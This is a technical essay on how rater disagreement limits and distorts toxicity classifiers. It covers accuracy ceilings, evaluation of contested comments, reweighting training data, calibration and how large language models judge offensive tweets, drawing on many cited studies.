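Having more people rate each test comment raises this ceiling, because a larger panel's majority is more predictable. Adding contested comments to the training set doesn't raise it, and neither does training on vote shares. A builder can also avoid the problem by scoring the model against the vote share or by giving it information about the raters.

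The ceiling is even lower on comments chosen because their votes were close. With 60% of people on the toxic side, a panel of five splits three to two for "toxic" 34.6% of the time and three to two against it 23.0% of the time. "Toxic" therefore wins exactly 60% of these close votes, which makes the ceiling 60% rather than 68%. For any vote decided by one rater, the ceiling equals the proportion of people on the larger side.

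In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues (2021) had five raters judge whether each of 10,753 tweets about Covid-19, Black Lives Matter and the 2020 US election was offensive. Rair, Goupil and colleagues (2025) trained six language models on these tweets in *When Annotators Disagree, Topology Explains*. The best model, RoBERTa-Large, correctly classified 95% of the test tweets on which the raters were unanimous, 82% of those on which they split four to one, and 62% of those on which they split three to two.

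Nobody knows what proportion of people would find each tweet offensive, but if every proportion from 0 to 100% were equally common, the ceiling on accuracy would be 98% for unanimous tweets, 89% for four-to-one tweets and 66% for three-to-two tweets. That assumption implies that each type of vote makes up a third of the tweets, which is not far from the 42%, 30% and 28% in the test set. Between four-to-one and three-to-two tweets, the ceiling falls by 23 points and the model's accuracy falls by about 20. On this rough calculation, unsettled answers account for nearly all of the drop, and the best possible model would gain only about four points on the three-to-two tweets. All six models scored between 60% and 62% on those tweets, although some were much smaller than others. A ceiling would produce that pattern, but so would a weakness that all six share.

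A model can agree with raters more often than two raters agree with each other, though people sometimes treat agreement between raters as the ceiling. If 60% of people call a comment toxic, two random people agree about it only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), while a model that always answers "toxic" agrees with a random person 60% of the time and with the majority of a panel of five 68% of the time. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) make this case with simulations in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*. Bisharat and colleagues saw it in their own data, where individual raters averaged a macro-F1 of 0.53 against the majority of the other four, while their best models reached 0.68 to 0.70 against the majority of all five. The two comparisons aren't quite equivalent, but a model that beats individual raters is no cause for suspicion.

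### What happens inside a model

Rair and colleagues studied how a trained model arranges ambiguous tweets internally. RoBERTa-Large turns each tweet into a list of 1,024 numbers, and its last step computes the answer from that list. They analysed these lists with Mapper, a method that summarises the shape of a large set of points. Mapper places the tweets along a line, for example by how far each lies in the direction from the average inoffensive tweet to the average offensive one. It cuts the line into 40 overlapping intervals, clusters similar tweets within each interval, and links clusters that share a tweet. This produces separate groups of linked clusters.

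Rair and colleagues then counted the groups in which at least 90% of tweets had the same label. They did this once with the raters' majority labels and once with the model's predictions, and averaged over six ways of placing the tweets on a line:

| Vote | Groups uniform by majority label | Groups uniform by prediction | Groups where the commonest label and prediction match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 82% | 99.5% | 97% |
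| 4–1 | 55% | 98% | 94% |
| 3–2 | 32% | 98% | 78% |

Raters split three to two on some tweets. In nearly every group of these tweets, the model gives every tweet the same label, although the majority labels within most of the groups are mixed. Rair and colleagues interpret this as overconfidence. They also show three such tweets on which the model was 96–97% confident, and it went against the majority on two of them.

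The purity figures are weaker evidence of overconfidence than they look. The lists of numbers come from just before the model's last step, so tweets with similar lists will nearly always get the same answer, whether the model is 55% or 99% sure of it. The fall in label purity is partly due to class balance, since 21% of the unanimous test tweets are offensive, compared with 45% of the three-to-two ones. About 79% of a random group of unanimous tweets would already share a label. The pattern also varies between models, and with BERT-Base only 59% of the three-to-two groups had uniform predictions. The high confidence scores are more direct evidence, but they cover only three hand-picked tweets.

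The study also cannot identify a cause, because Rair and colleagues trained every model on majority labels and the same mix of tweets. Raters had split three to two on 29% of the training tweets, so a severe shortage of contested examples is unlikely to be the cause here.

### Does confidence fall when raters disagree?

A model trained on majority labels may learn to be certain even about comments that divide people. Bisharat and colleagues found that their model's confidence was a poor guide to rater disagreement, with a correlation of only 0.12 in size between the two. They also tested whether the model's uncertainty could detect contested comments, which they defined as those where no grade got four of the five votes. It ranked a random contested comment above a random clear one 54% of the time (an AUROC of 0.54), compared with 50% for guessing. The model's error rate was nevertheless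 1.9 times as high on contested comments as on clear ones. The researchers call the link between disagreement and error "partly mechanical", because a majority label is fragile where the votes are close.

Results on Civil Comments are more encouraging. Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, trained a simple classifier on majority labels, using only counts of words and word pairs. Its confidence identified the quarter of comments with the most disagreement with an AUROC of 0.70, while the confidence of a cheap commercial model with no training on the dataset did no better than chance (0.46). On a smaller set of 435 comments, the confidence of purpose-built toxicity classifiers also tracked disagreement, with an AUROC of up to 0.77. One of them was the original version of Detoxify, an open-source classifier trained on Jigsaw's copy of the Wikipedia comments. So a model trained on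 Detox's majority labels can still be less confident about comments that divide people.

The two results probably differ because the detection tasks differ. Civil Comments contains many comments that are indisputably harmless, and the classifier that reached 0.70 used only counts of words and word pairs. Its score may therefore largely reflect how well it separates comments with rude words from comments without them. Bisharat and colleagues looked only at comments that most raters had already called cyberbullying, which removes that easy contrast. Majority-trained models may be able to identify the kind of comment that raters dispute, but be almost unable to estimate how much they dispute it.

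### Can contested comments harm the clear ones?

Older research raised the opposite concern, that contested examples in training make a model worse at clear ones. *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models*, by Beigman Klebanov and Beigman, divides items into easy ones, on which every rater agrees, and hard ones, on which each rater in effect picks a label at random. The probabilities may be uneven and may differ between raters. Some hard items will look easy because all the raters happened to pick the same label. The paper recommends keeping hard items out of test sets because nobody can say what their correct label is. Doing this for a toxicity classifier would hide its failures on contested comments.

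*Learning with Annotation Noise* (Beigman and Beigman Klebanov, 2009) calculates how large "hard case bias", the share of easy test items that a model gets wrong because of hard items in its training data, could be. For example, a classifier might separate two classes with a straight line, with all the hard items in a narrow band just to one side of the best line. If each hard item is equally likely to get either label, one label may by chance outnumber the other by roughly the square root of the number of hard items. The classifier can then reduce its training errors by moving the line to the far side of the band, which misclassifies any easy items between the old line and the new one.

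The chance surplus grows more slowly than the dataset, so for a classifier that minimises its number of errors, the harm shrinks as the data grow. With 10,000 items, 15% of them hard, Beigman and Beigman Klebanov couldn't rule out a hard case bias of about 1%. Their result is worse for the voted perceptron, an older method that adjusts the line after each mistake. A mislabelled item far from the line moves it a long way, so hard items in a distant cluster can keep displacing it, and the harm may not shrink even with a very large dataset. Both results assume the worst possible arrangement of hard items, and the perceptron proof also simplifies how the method behaves.

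Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2014), in *Difficult Cases*, then looked for the effect in real data. Twenty raters had marked whether each new word in a text was related in meaning to an earlier one. A word counted as easy if at most two raters, or at least 17, had marked it as related. Of the other words, those with a majority of at least 60% counted as hard and the rest as very hard. The classifier was again a straight line, this time a linear support vector machine, and it used only two measurements per word. The results are averages over 25 random splits of the data:

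| Training items | Accuracy on easy test items | Accuracy on hard test items |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 78.1% | 64.3% |
| Easy and 100 hard | 77.9% | 64.5% |
| Easy and hard | 76.4% | 65.4% |
| Easy, hard and very hard | 76.1% | 65.0% |
| Hard | 62.0% | 62.6% |

Adding all the hard items lowered scores on easy test items by 1.7 points and raised them on hard ones by 1.1, and both differences were statistically significant. The gain fits the idea that contested examples help with contested cases, although it is small and may come partly from having more data. The loss shows that hard case bias occurs outside the worst case, since the hard items in this study lay both near the line and far from it. A language model with hundreds of millions of parameters is much more flexible than a straight line based on two measurements, and may be able to fit the hard items without doing worse on the easy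 ones, but it is also better at memorising the hard items.

A three-to-two vote is weak evidence of whether any single tweet is offensive, but a model can learn more from many such votes than from random labels. Leonardelli and colleagues trained a BERT model on 900 tweets whose annotators had split three to two, then replaced the majority labels with random ones and trained it again. Its F1 on test tweets of all agreement levels fell from 0.64 to 0.51.

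## Testing a classifier separately on contested comments

An overall score can hide failures on contested comments, so a builder has to score those comments separately. With the individual votes, this takes four steps:

1. Sort the test comments into disagreement levels, such as unanimous, one dissenter, and two or more dissenters. Fix the levels before looking at the model's answers, and set aside exact ties, which have no majority label.
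2. For each level, report precision and recall, along with the number of toxic and non-toxic comments.
3. Give each score a confidence interval.
4. Compare each score with the ceiling that rater disagreement sets, and with trivial predictors, such as one that calls every comment toxic.

Suppose that a test set has 2,000 comments, 100 of them contested, and that a model's answers come out like this:

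| | Toxic, flagged | Toxic, missed | Non-toxic, flagged | Non-toxic, passed | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 153 | 17 | 17 | 1,713 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Contested | 18 | 27 | 22 | 33 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| All | 171 | 44 | 39 | 1,746 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The model has an overall accuracy of 96% and an F1 of 0.80, but its accuracy on the contested comments is only 51%. It flags 40% of the toxic ones and also 40% of the non-toxic ones, so a flagged comment is no more likely to be toxic than an unflagged one. A program that flagged every contested comment would get a higher F1. If a share s of the comments is toxic, that program has a precision of s and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 2s/(1 + s), which is 0.62 here.

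The contested group is also small, so its scores are imprecise. A 95% confidence interval for a proportion p measured on n comments is roughly p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n). The contested recall of 0.40 comes from 45 comments, so the interval runs from 0.26 to 0.54. Narrowing it to five points either way would take about 370 toxic contested comments, and at the rate in this example, the builder would need a test set of more than 16,000 comments to find that many. (F1 has no formula this simple. The usual method is to redraw the test comments at random, with replacement, a thousand times and take the range that covers the middle 95% of the scores.)

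A cheaper way is to put more contested comments into the test set, as Leonardelli and colleagues recommend. Nobody knows which comments are contested until raters have voted, so for their own tweets they first ran five slightly different classifiers, then sent raters equal numbers of tweets on which the classifiers had split 5–0, 4–1 and 3–2. The classifiers' agreement correlated with the raters' at 0.51, which was enough that raters split 3–2 on 28% of the labelled tweets. The overall score on such a test set no longer estimates performance on ordinary comments. A builder can get that estimate by weighting the accuracy at each level of agreement by that level's share of ordinary comments.

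### Detox: the most contested tenth

Kanclerz and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on Wikipedia Detox. They used the aggression labels and tried to predict how each rater had voted on each comment. Their basic model uses only the comment's text. fastText converts the text into 300 numbers, and logistic regression, a simple classifier, turns a weighted sum of those numbers into a probability. The researchers randomly divided their 2,450 raters into ten groups. They trained the model on the votes of nine groups, tested it on the tenth group's votes on a different set of comments, and repeated this until every group had served as the test group. Neither the test comments nor the test raters therefore appeared in the training data.

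They then built personalised versions, which also receive information about the rater, taken from votes on a third set of comments. The simplest version receives at most six numbers describing how often the rater sides with the others. The most detailed receives the following for each of up to 20 comments that the rater has already judged: its text as 300 numbers, its entropy score, the share of raters who found it non-aggressive, this rater's own vote, and whether that vote matched the majority. It worked best with the 18 most contested comments that the rater had seen.

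The best personalised model beat the text-only model by over 10 percentage points of F1 for the "aggressive" class on the full test set. On the most contested tenth of comments, F1 rose from 21.3% with the text-only model to 44.0% with the personalised model, the largest gain at any level of disagreement.

The text-only model does poorly partly because its accuracy is capped. It predicts the same answer for every rater, so when raters split six to four on a comment, it must get at least four votes wrong. The personalised model avoids this limit because it can predict different answers for different raters.

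But this limit alone does not explain an F1 as low as 21.3%. If 40% to 50% of the votes on these comments were for "aggressive", labelling every comment aggressive would give an F1 of 57% to 67%, well above even the personalised model's. With an F1 of 21.3%, a precision of 40% to 60% implies a recall of only 13% to 15%, so the text-only model probably missed about six in seven of the "aggressive" votes.

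The likely reason is the decision threshold. Suppose the model correctly estimates that 45% of people would find a comment aggressive. With the usual threshold of 0.5, it predicts "not aggressive" for every rater and misses all the "aggressive" votes. Lowering the threshold could raise the F1 considerably without any change to the model. The result is good evidence that the text-only model rarely flags contested comments, but weaker evidence that it can't tell them apart. A builder should also report a score that doesn't depend on the threshold, such as the AUROC within each level.

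Splitting the raters into groups can also reveal failures. *Designing Evaluations of Machine Learning Models for Subjective Inference* (Balayn and Bozzon, 2019) sorted the raters of the Detox toxicity set by how often they departed from the majority. A logistic regression trained on majority labels was least accurate for the raters who departed most often. Adding facts about the rater, such as age and gender, helped but didn't close the gap. Some of that gap is inevitable, since a model that learns to predict the majority label will disagree with raters who reject that label. Balayn and Bozzon also recommend publishing the size of each group. Their data had 1,862 raters aged 18 to 30 but only 30 over 60, too few to measure the model's accuracy for that group reliably.

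### A benchmark made mostly of clear cases

Most entrants in the 2020 round of OffensEval, a competition in detecting offensive tweets, reported an F1 above 0.90. Leonardelli and colleagues were getting about 0.75 on their own tweets and suspected that the competition's test set contained few contested ones. They drew 1,173 of its English tweets at random, had five new raters label each, and then scored 81 of the submitted systems at each level of agreement:

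| Vote | Share of tweets | Offensive | Not offensive | Mean F1 of 81 systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 75.6% | 132 | 755 | 0.915 |
| 4–1 | 14.8% | 105 | 68 | 0.817 |
| 3–2 | 9.6% | 59 | 54 | 0.656 |

The high scores therefore depend heavily on the three quarters of tweets on which everyone agreed. The bottom row covers only 113 tweets, so any one system's accuracy is uncertain by about nine points either way. Averaging 81 systems doesn't reduce this uncertainty much, because they all classified the same tweets. The fall from 0.915 to 0.656 is still too large to be due to chance.

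The skew may be natural, since a builder who labels a random sample of comments may well end up with mostly clear cases without selecting for them. Leonardelli and colleagues ran their five classifiers on the roughly 400,000 tweets from which they drew their sample, and the classifiers were unanimous on 92% of them. The labelled sample showed how often raters split when the classifiers were unanimous and when they weren't. Projecting those rates onto the full collection gave unanimous raters on 68.5% of tweets, one dissenter on 19.1% and a three-to-two vote on 12.4%, which is close to the mix in OffensEval.

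Raters also disagree more often about offensive comments than about others. In the OffensEval sample, 59 of the 296 offensive tweets (20%) had a three-to-two vote, compared with 54 of the 877 other tweets (6%). The gap is wider in the projection for the 400,000 tweets, at 39% against 9%. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* reports that raters disagreed on 68% of the HateXplain test posts labelled offensive, 51% of those labelled hate speech and 36% of those labelled normal.

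This complicates comparisons between levels, because scores change with the share of offensive tweets even when the classifier is equally good at every level. If a classifier caught 90% of offensive tweets and wrongly flagged 5% of the others at each level, the numbers in the table would give it an F1 for the offensive class of 0.82 on unanimous tweets and 0.93 on three-to-two tweets. Its macro-F1 would also rise, from 0.89 to 0.92. Leonardelli and colleagues don't state which of the two scores they used, but because both would rise, the class mix can't explain why the OffensEval systems did worse on contested tweets, and it probably hides some of the decline.

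Accuracy has the opposite bias and favors the unanimous tweets, because answering "not offensive" every time is right for 85% of them but only 48% of the three-to-two ones. The best protection against both biases is to report results for each class separately at each level of agreement. On HateXplain's disputed posts, for example, a model trained on majority labels classified 74% of the hate speech correctly but only 45% of the offensive posts. Its overall accuracy on disputed posts, 58%, doesn't show this difference.

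### Scoring a classifier against everyone's opinion

Even when the test set is split by level of agreement, a model gets full credit for matching the majority label on a comment that raters split six to four, although four in ten people would think that label wrong. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) instead measure what proportion of people would agree with each of the model's decisions. Scoring the model against every individual vote would come close, but some votes are slips. They therefore try to recover each rater's *primary label*, the label the rater would give most often if asked about the same comment many times without remembering earlier answers.

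They start from comments that the same rater labelled twice. Let f be the probability that a vote differs from the rater's primary label. For a yes-or-no question, the two votes differ when exactly one of them is a slip, so raters contradict themselves at the rate

r = 2f(1 − f), which gives f = (1 − √(1 − 2r))/2.

Gordon and colleagues used the version of Civil Comments that Jigsaw released for a later Kaggle contest. That version contains about 100,000 repeated labels, too few to estimate f for each comment, so they pooled comments with similar vote shares. For comments that 55% to 60% of votes called "toxic", raters contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which gives an f of 0.176.

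The next step removes the slips from the vote share. If a* is the share of raters whose primary label is "toxic", the observed share a consists of the primary "toxic" votes that came through and the "not toxic" votes that flipped:

a = (1 − f)a* + f(1 − a*), which gives a* = (a − f)/(1 − 2f).

For a comment with a six-to-four vote, a* is (0.6 − 0.176)/(1 − 0.352), or 0.65, so slips had made the comment look slightly more contested than it was. If the minority's share is smaller than f, the method treats the comment as unanimous. Finally, the method draws ten labels at random for each comment according to a* and scores the model against all of them with any ordinary measure.

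The researchers applied this to an imaginary "oracle" that always gives the majority label, and to a real model built on a popular design from the contest:

| | Precision | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle, against majority labels | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Oracle, against primary labels | 0.774 | 0.494 | 0.734 |
| Real model, against majority labels | 0.527 | 0.827 | 0.973 |
| Real model, against primary labels | 0.514 | 0.499 | 0.726 |

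The oracle's recall of 0.494 means that about half of all "toxic" opinions concern comments that the majority considers acceptable, so a site that follows the majority perfectly will leave those comments up. For comparison, the oracle's accuracy was 99.7% in a task where people identified which meaning of a word a sentence uses.

The oracle's accuracy is the highest that any classifier could achieve, but its scores on the measures in the table are not upper limits, although Gordon and colleagues describe them that way. Flagging every comment would give a recall of 1, and the real model's recall already slightly exceeds the oracle's. The oracle's AUROC is low partly because it outputs only yes or no, and so can't rank a comment that 40% of people find toxic above one that nobody does. A model that predicted vote shares would rank comments better. The oracle is better understood as a reference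 point, and researchers can estimate its scores from about 1,000 labelled comments before anyone trains a model.

The numbers also depend on how one estimates slips. With no correction, the oracle's recall is 0.413. Estimating f from patterns of agreement between raters, which needs no repeated labels, raises it to 0.623. To check their correction, the researchers took 577 comments that at least one rater had labelled three or more times and treated each rater's most common answer as the primary label. The correction closed 27% of the gap between the oracle's measured accuracy and its accuracy against those answers, leaving most of the error in place. One probable source of error is that raters may remember their earlier answers, which would make them look more consistent than they are.

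### How large language models do

Many builders now skip training and simply ask a large language model whether a comment is toxic. Lu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Is LLM an Overconfident Judge?*, tested twelve such models from 2023 and 2024 on the full dataset of Leonardelli and colleagues. Each model received a definition of offensive language and a tweet, and answered yes or no. The table adds trivial predictors, calculated from the number of offensive tweets at each level:

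| | 5–0 | 4–1 | 3–2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy** | | | |
| GPT-4o | 94.0% | 80.7% | 59.9% |
| Average of six closed models | 88.3% | 71.9% | 57.4% |
| Average of six open models | 86.1% | 69.2% | 56.4% |
| Always "not offensive" | 80.9% | 64.7% | 54.6% |
| **F1 for "offensive"** | | | |
| GPT-4o | 85.2% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Average of six closed models | 76.7% | 69.4% | 61.7% |
| Average of six open models | 72.8% | 67.9% | 63.4% |
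| Always "offensive" | 32.1% | 52.1% | 62.4% |

On tweets that raters split three to two on, the models are barely more accurate than a program that never flags a tweet, and their F1 is about the same as that of a program that flags every tweet. GPT-4o has the highest overall accuracy of the twelve models but the lowest F1 on these tweets. Frequent flagging raises F1 when nearly half the tweets are offensive. Most of the other models flag often, and on average they labeled only 46% of the non-offensive tweets in this group correctly.

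Overall accuracy depends heavily on the mix of agreement levels. GPT-4o's accuracy on the whole dataset is 80%, but the dataset has a far larger share of contested tweets than ordinary Twitter. With the projected mix of 68.5%, 19.1% and 12.4%, it would score about 87%.

Lu and colleagues also compared kinds of language within the tweets that raters disagreed about. Four models averaged an F1 of 83.8% on tweets with swearing and 54.6% on sarcastic tweets, which the researchers interpreted as a weakness with sarcasm. But 71% of the swearing tweets were offensive by majority vote, compared with 31% of the sarcastic ones, so labeling every tweet offensive would score 83% on swearing and 47% on sarcasm. The models beat that baseline by more on sarcastic tweets (about seven points) than on tweets with swearing (about one point).

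When Lu and colleagues asked a model the same question five times, with different amounts of randomness, it nearly always gave the same answer, even on tweets that split the raters three to two. Corrected for chance, agreement among a model's own answers stayed above 0.75, while agreement between different models on those tweets was often below 0.4. Each model seems to apply a fairly fixed standard, and these standards differ between models, much as they do between raters. Asking one model repeatedly is therefore a poor way to find out whether people would disagree.

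Asking models to estimate how much raters disagree doesn't work much better. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, asked models with 8 billion to 671 billion parameters to estimate the proportion of raters who had called a post hateful. On posts where at least a third of raters had dissented from the majority, the estimates were off by 21 to 24 percentage points on average, depending on the type of model and prompt. Answering "50%" for all of these posts would never be off by more than 17 points, although the same answer would do badly on posts that raters agreed about. Across five datasets, most of them about emotions or chatbot answers, models trained to reason through problems with checkable answers usually did worse on high-disagreement items than comparable models without that training. On hate speech alone,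 the two did about equally well. Increasing model size improved predictions of the majority label more reliably than predictions of disagreement.

Newer models still make more errors on contested comments than on unanimous ones. One example is GPT-5.6 Terra on an Arabic sexism dataset released in *What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026).

### Is the training mix to blame?

A classifier's lower accuracy on contested comments does not show that its training mix caused the drop. Lu and colleagues tested twelve models that had not been trained on the tweets' labels, and accuracy still fell as raters disagreed more. This isn't conclusive, because the models' developers may have trained them on clear-cut toxicity labels at an earlier stage. Even a model that Leonardelli and colleagues trained only on tweets that split raters three to two did better on unanimous ones.

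People also match the majority label less often on contested comments. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), an expert relabelled 120 TikTok comments that crowd workers had judged for hostility to immigrants. The expert matched the crowd's label on 96% of the 81 unanimous comments but only 72% of the 39 split ones. Leonardelli and colleagues relabelled the OffensEval tweets, and their new majority label differed from the competition's official label on 75 of them. About half of these were among the 113 tweets where the new vote was three to two. The official labels therefore matched the new majority on about two thirds of the contested tweets and 96% of the rest.

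In all these comparisons except those with the expert's labels and the official labels, the same votes set both a comment's level of agreement and the label used to score the model. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) separates the two, on a range of text-labelling tasks with three human labels per text. Two people's labels determine whether a text is clear or ambiguous, and the language model is scored against the third person's label. Each person takes a turn as the third. In the studies where people agreed reasonably well, 13 models matched the third person on about 89% of clear texts and 66% of ambiguous ones. The models also disagreed more with one another on the ambiguous texts, and the paper attributes much of the gap to ambiguity in the texts or the instructions, not to errors peculiar to the models. A builder with ten votes per comment can do the same by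 using five to set the level of agreement and the other five to score the model.

To find out whether the training mix matters, a builder has to train two models on the same number of comments, one on mostly clear comments and the other on a set with more contested ones, and compare their scores on the same contested test comments. Because the test set is the same for both models, its ceiling and class mix can't account for a difference between the scores.

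## Changing the mix of training comments

Most builders train on whatever mix of clear and contested comments their sampling produced. They can instead drop the contested comments, or give them more influence in one of three ways. They can collect more by paying raters to label more contested comments. They can resample the dataset by copying contested comments or discarding clear ones. Or they can reweight, which leaves the dataset unchanged and multiplies each comment's loss by a number that depends on how much raters disagreed about it. Only collecting adds new information about contested comments.

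### What reweighting costs

To give every disagreement level a chosen share of the training loss, the builder gives each comment the weight

w = target share of its level ÷ natural share of its level.

Suppose a dataset has 100,000 comments, and the builder wants three levels to count equally:

| Disagreement level | Natural share | Target share | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 80% | 33.3% | 0.42 |
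| One dissenter | 15% | 33.3% | 2.22 |
| Two or more dissenters | 5% | 33.3% | 6.67 |

The average weight is 1, so the overall size of the loss stays about the same. But a few comments now carry much of the weight, and an average that leans on a few comments is less reliable. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size,

(sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights),

which is about 32,000 here. A weighted average over these 100,000 comments is roughly as noisy as a plain average over 32,000. A neural network is not an average, so the figure is only a guide, but the cost is real.

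The builder can resample to the same target by discarding clear comments until every level has 5,000, but this leaves only 15,000 comments in total. Copying comments until every level has 80,000 avoids that loss, but each of the most contested comments then appears 16 times, which makes its label easy to memorise. Either way, the most contested level still has only 5,000 different comments.

Equal thirds is an arbitrary target. Shares of 60%, 25% and 15% would triple the influence of the most contested comments and still leave an effective sample of about 76,000.

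Weights may also have little effect once a large model has memorised the labels. The gradient on a comment's score is now w(p − y), where w is the comment's weight, p the model's prediction and y the label. After memorisation, p − y is close to zero, so multiplying it by 6.67 makes little difference. Weights therefore matter most early in training, or for a model too small to memorise its training set.

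### Why class and disagreement need balancing together

Toxic comments are contested more often than others, so changing the share of toxic comments in the training data also changes the share of contested ones, and vice versa. Leonardelli and colleagues' projection for their 400,000 tweets puts the natural mix at 11.4% offensive tweets and 12.4% tweets with a three-to-two vote. Giving the three disagreement levels equal weight would raise the offensive share to 20%, and giving offensive and non-offensive tweets equal weight would raise the three-to-two share to 24%. Many builders already oversample toxic comments, so they have probably added contested ones without intending to.

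Filtering out contested tweets, by contrast, lowers the offensive share. It falls to 8% if the builder drops every tweet with a three-to-two vote, and to 5% if only unanimous tweets remain. A model trained on the remaining tweets may flag less often simply because it has seen fewer offensive examples.

A builder who balances by disagreement alone therefore can't tell whether a higher recall comes from the contested comments or from the extra toxic ones. The solution is to treat each combination of class and disagreement level as a group and to compute the weights for the groups. For the 400,000 tweets, six equal groups would need these weights:

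| Majority label and vote | Natural share | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Not offensive, 5–0 | 65.1% | 0.26 |
| Not offensive, 4–1 | 15.5% | 1.08 |
| Not offensive, 3–2 | 7.9% | 2.10 |
| Offensive, 3–2 | 4.5% | 3.73 |
| Offensive, 4–1 | 3.6% | 4.65 |
| Offensive, 5–0 | 3.4% | 4.91 |

Tweets that all five raters found offensive are the rarest in this collection and get the largest weight. Full balancing reduces the effective sample to 36% of its nominal size, compared with 61% for balancing by disagreement alone. To test only the effect of disagreement, a builder can keep the natural class shares in every training set and vary the mix of disagreement levels within each class.

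### Why balancing upsets calibration

A model is calibrated if, among comments to which it gives a 30% probability of being toxic, about 30% are toxic. Reweighting breaks calibration because the model learns the probabilities of the reweighted data.

If 10% of comments are toxic and class weights raise their effective share to 50%, the model's odds of "toxic" become nine times too high for every comment, so a comment with a true probability of 10% gets 50%. Subtracting ln 9, or about 2.2, from the model's score before converting it into a probability corrects the error.

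Disagreement weights distort probabilities in a different way. Suppose 20% of people would call a comment toxic. A panel of five raters then produces a toxic majority 5.8% of the time, nearly always by three votes to two. The non-toxic majorities are often unanimous or four to one, so they get smaller weights. With the weights from the first example, a model that learned the reweighted data perfectly would give the comment a 12.9% chance of a toxic majority. The same calculation for other comments gives:

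| People who would call the comment toxic | True chance of a toxic majority | Weighted model's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 20% | 5.8% | 12.9% |
| 35% | 23.5% | 30.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

Disagreement weights shrink the model's scores, which moves its estimates towards 50%. Dividing the scores by about 0.7 almost exactly restores the true values. Class weights shift the scores instead. A builder can correct both effects by using held-out comments with the natural mix to fit two constants, one to add to the score and one to divide it by. Bisharat and colleagues used the same kind of division to correct overconfidence.

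No estimate in the table crosses 50%, so for a model that learns perfectly, disagreement weights wouldn't change any decisions at the usual threshold. They can improve decisions only if the model has too little capacity or data to learn everything, and the extra weight leads it to learn patterns it would otherwise miss. Experiments are needed to find out whether that happens.

### Balancing Wikipedia Detox

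Balayn and colleagues balanced the Detox toxicity set by agreement and toxicity together. After removing the lowest-quality raters, they resampled the data so that comments with high and low agreement were equally common in both classes. They then trained logistic regression on the words of each comment, with rarer words counting for more. One version learned from majority labels and another from the individual votes. A third learned from the individual votes and also received the rater's age, gender and education. All the accuracies in their table come from the balanced data:

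| Training labels | Accuracy against majority labels | Accuracy against individual votes |
|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Individual votes | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Individual votes and rater information | 0.77 | 0.70 |

The three versions barely differ. The table has no row for a model trained on the natural mix, so it can't show the effect of balancing. Balayn and colleagues report a benefit for raters who often disagree with the majority, but it came from adding the rater information.

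The master's thesis behind the paper, *On the fairness of crowdsourced training data and Machine Learning models* (Balayn, 2018), gives more detail. Balayn divided the comments into ten groups, by five levels of agreement and two classes, and drew the same number of votes from each. The rarest groups limited the size of the dataset, so each model trained on only about 9,300 votes, out of some 1.6 million toxicity votes in Detox. Balayn then compared a model trained on majority labels with one trained on individual votes and rater information. For raters who disagreed with the majority 30% to 40% of the time, only about 0.4% of the total, accuracy rose from 0.59 with the first model to 0.64 with the second (the thesis's concluding chapter gives 0.66). For those who nearly always agreed with the majority, it rose from 0.71 to 0.74. Both models trained on balanced data, so the gains again don't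 show whether changing the mix helps.

The thesis compares balanced and natural training sets of equal size, but describes the result mostly in words. Balayn grouped the test data in several ways, such as by how contested the comment was and how often the rater dissented, then measured the average performance across the groups and how even it was. Balancing by comment agreement raised the average but made performance less even. Balayn attributes this to the model learning most groups better but the votes with the lowest consensus less well. If that is right, balancing did not help with the comments it was meant for.

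There are two reasons not to rely on this result. The thesis's text describes both training sets as balanced by class, but its pseudo-code for the natural version keeps the natural class mix, in which toxic comments are rare. If the experiment followed the pseudo-code, the class mix could explain the higher average. Balayn also seems to have tested each model on data with the same mix as its training set, so the two models' scores come from different comments.

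Balayn tried balancing individual votes so that votes in the minority on a comment were as common as votes in the majority. This made performance more even between clear and contested comments, but much less even between demographic groups (by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1).

### Training on one level of agreement at a time

The best controlled evidence comes from Leonardelli and colleagues, who built three training sets of 900 tweets, one for each level of agreement among five raters. Every set had 300 tweets on each of the three topics, and half of the tweets were offensive by majority vote, so topic, class balance and size could not explain a difference in results. They trained BERT on each set and on combinations of the sets.

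They also ran two variations. In one, BERT first trained on a general collection of about 100,000 tweets labelled for abuse. In the other, it trained on two topics and was scored on the third, which cut the training sets by a third. Each F1 in the table is an average over the three topics:

| Training tweets | Number | F1 | F1 with general training first | F1 on a new topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
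| 5–0 | 900 | 0.746 | 0.757 | 0.719 |
| 4–1 | 900 | 0.734 | 0.753 | 0.677 |
| 3–2 | 900 | 0.639 | 0.683 | 0.567 |
| 5–0 and 4–1 | 1,800 | 0.755 | 0.756 | 0.732 |
| 5–0 and 3–2 | 1,800 | 0.723 | 0.730 | 0.714 |
| 4–1 and 3–2 | 1,800 | 0.728 | 0.724 | 0.659 |
| All three | 2,700 | 0.745 | 0.752 | 0.722 |

Tweets with a three-to-two vote were by far the least useful. Adding 900 of them to the 900 unanimous tweets lowered F1 from 0.746 to 0.723, even though it doubled the training set. The model trained on all 2,700 tweets did no better than the one trained on only the 900 unanimous tweets.

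The middle column applies to a builder who already has a general classifier and wants to adapt it to a particular site. General training alone gave an F1 of 0.667. Adding 900 unanimous tweets on the right topics raised this by 9 points, while adding 900 tweets on which raters split three to two raised it by less than 2. However, half of those unanimous tweets were offensive, whereas a random sample of 900 tweets would contain only about 30 that all five raters found offensive.

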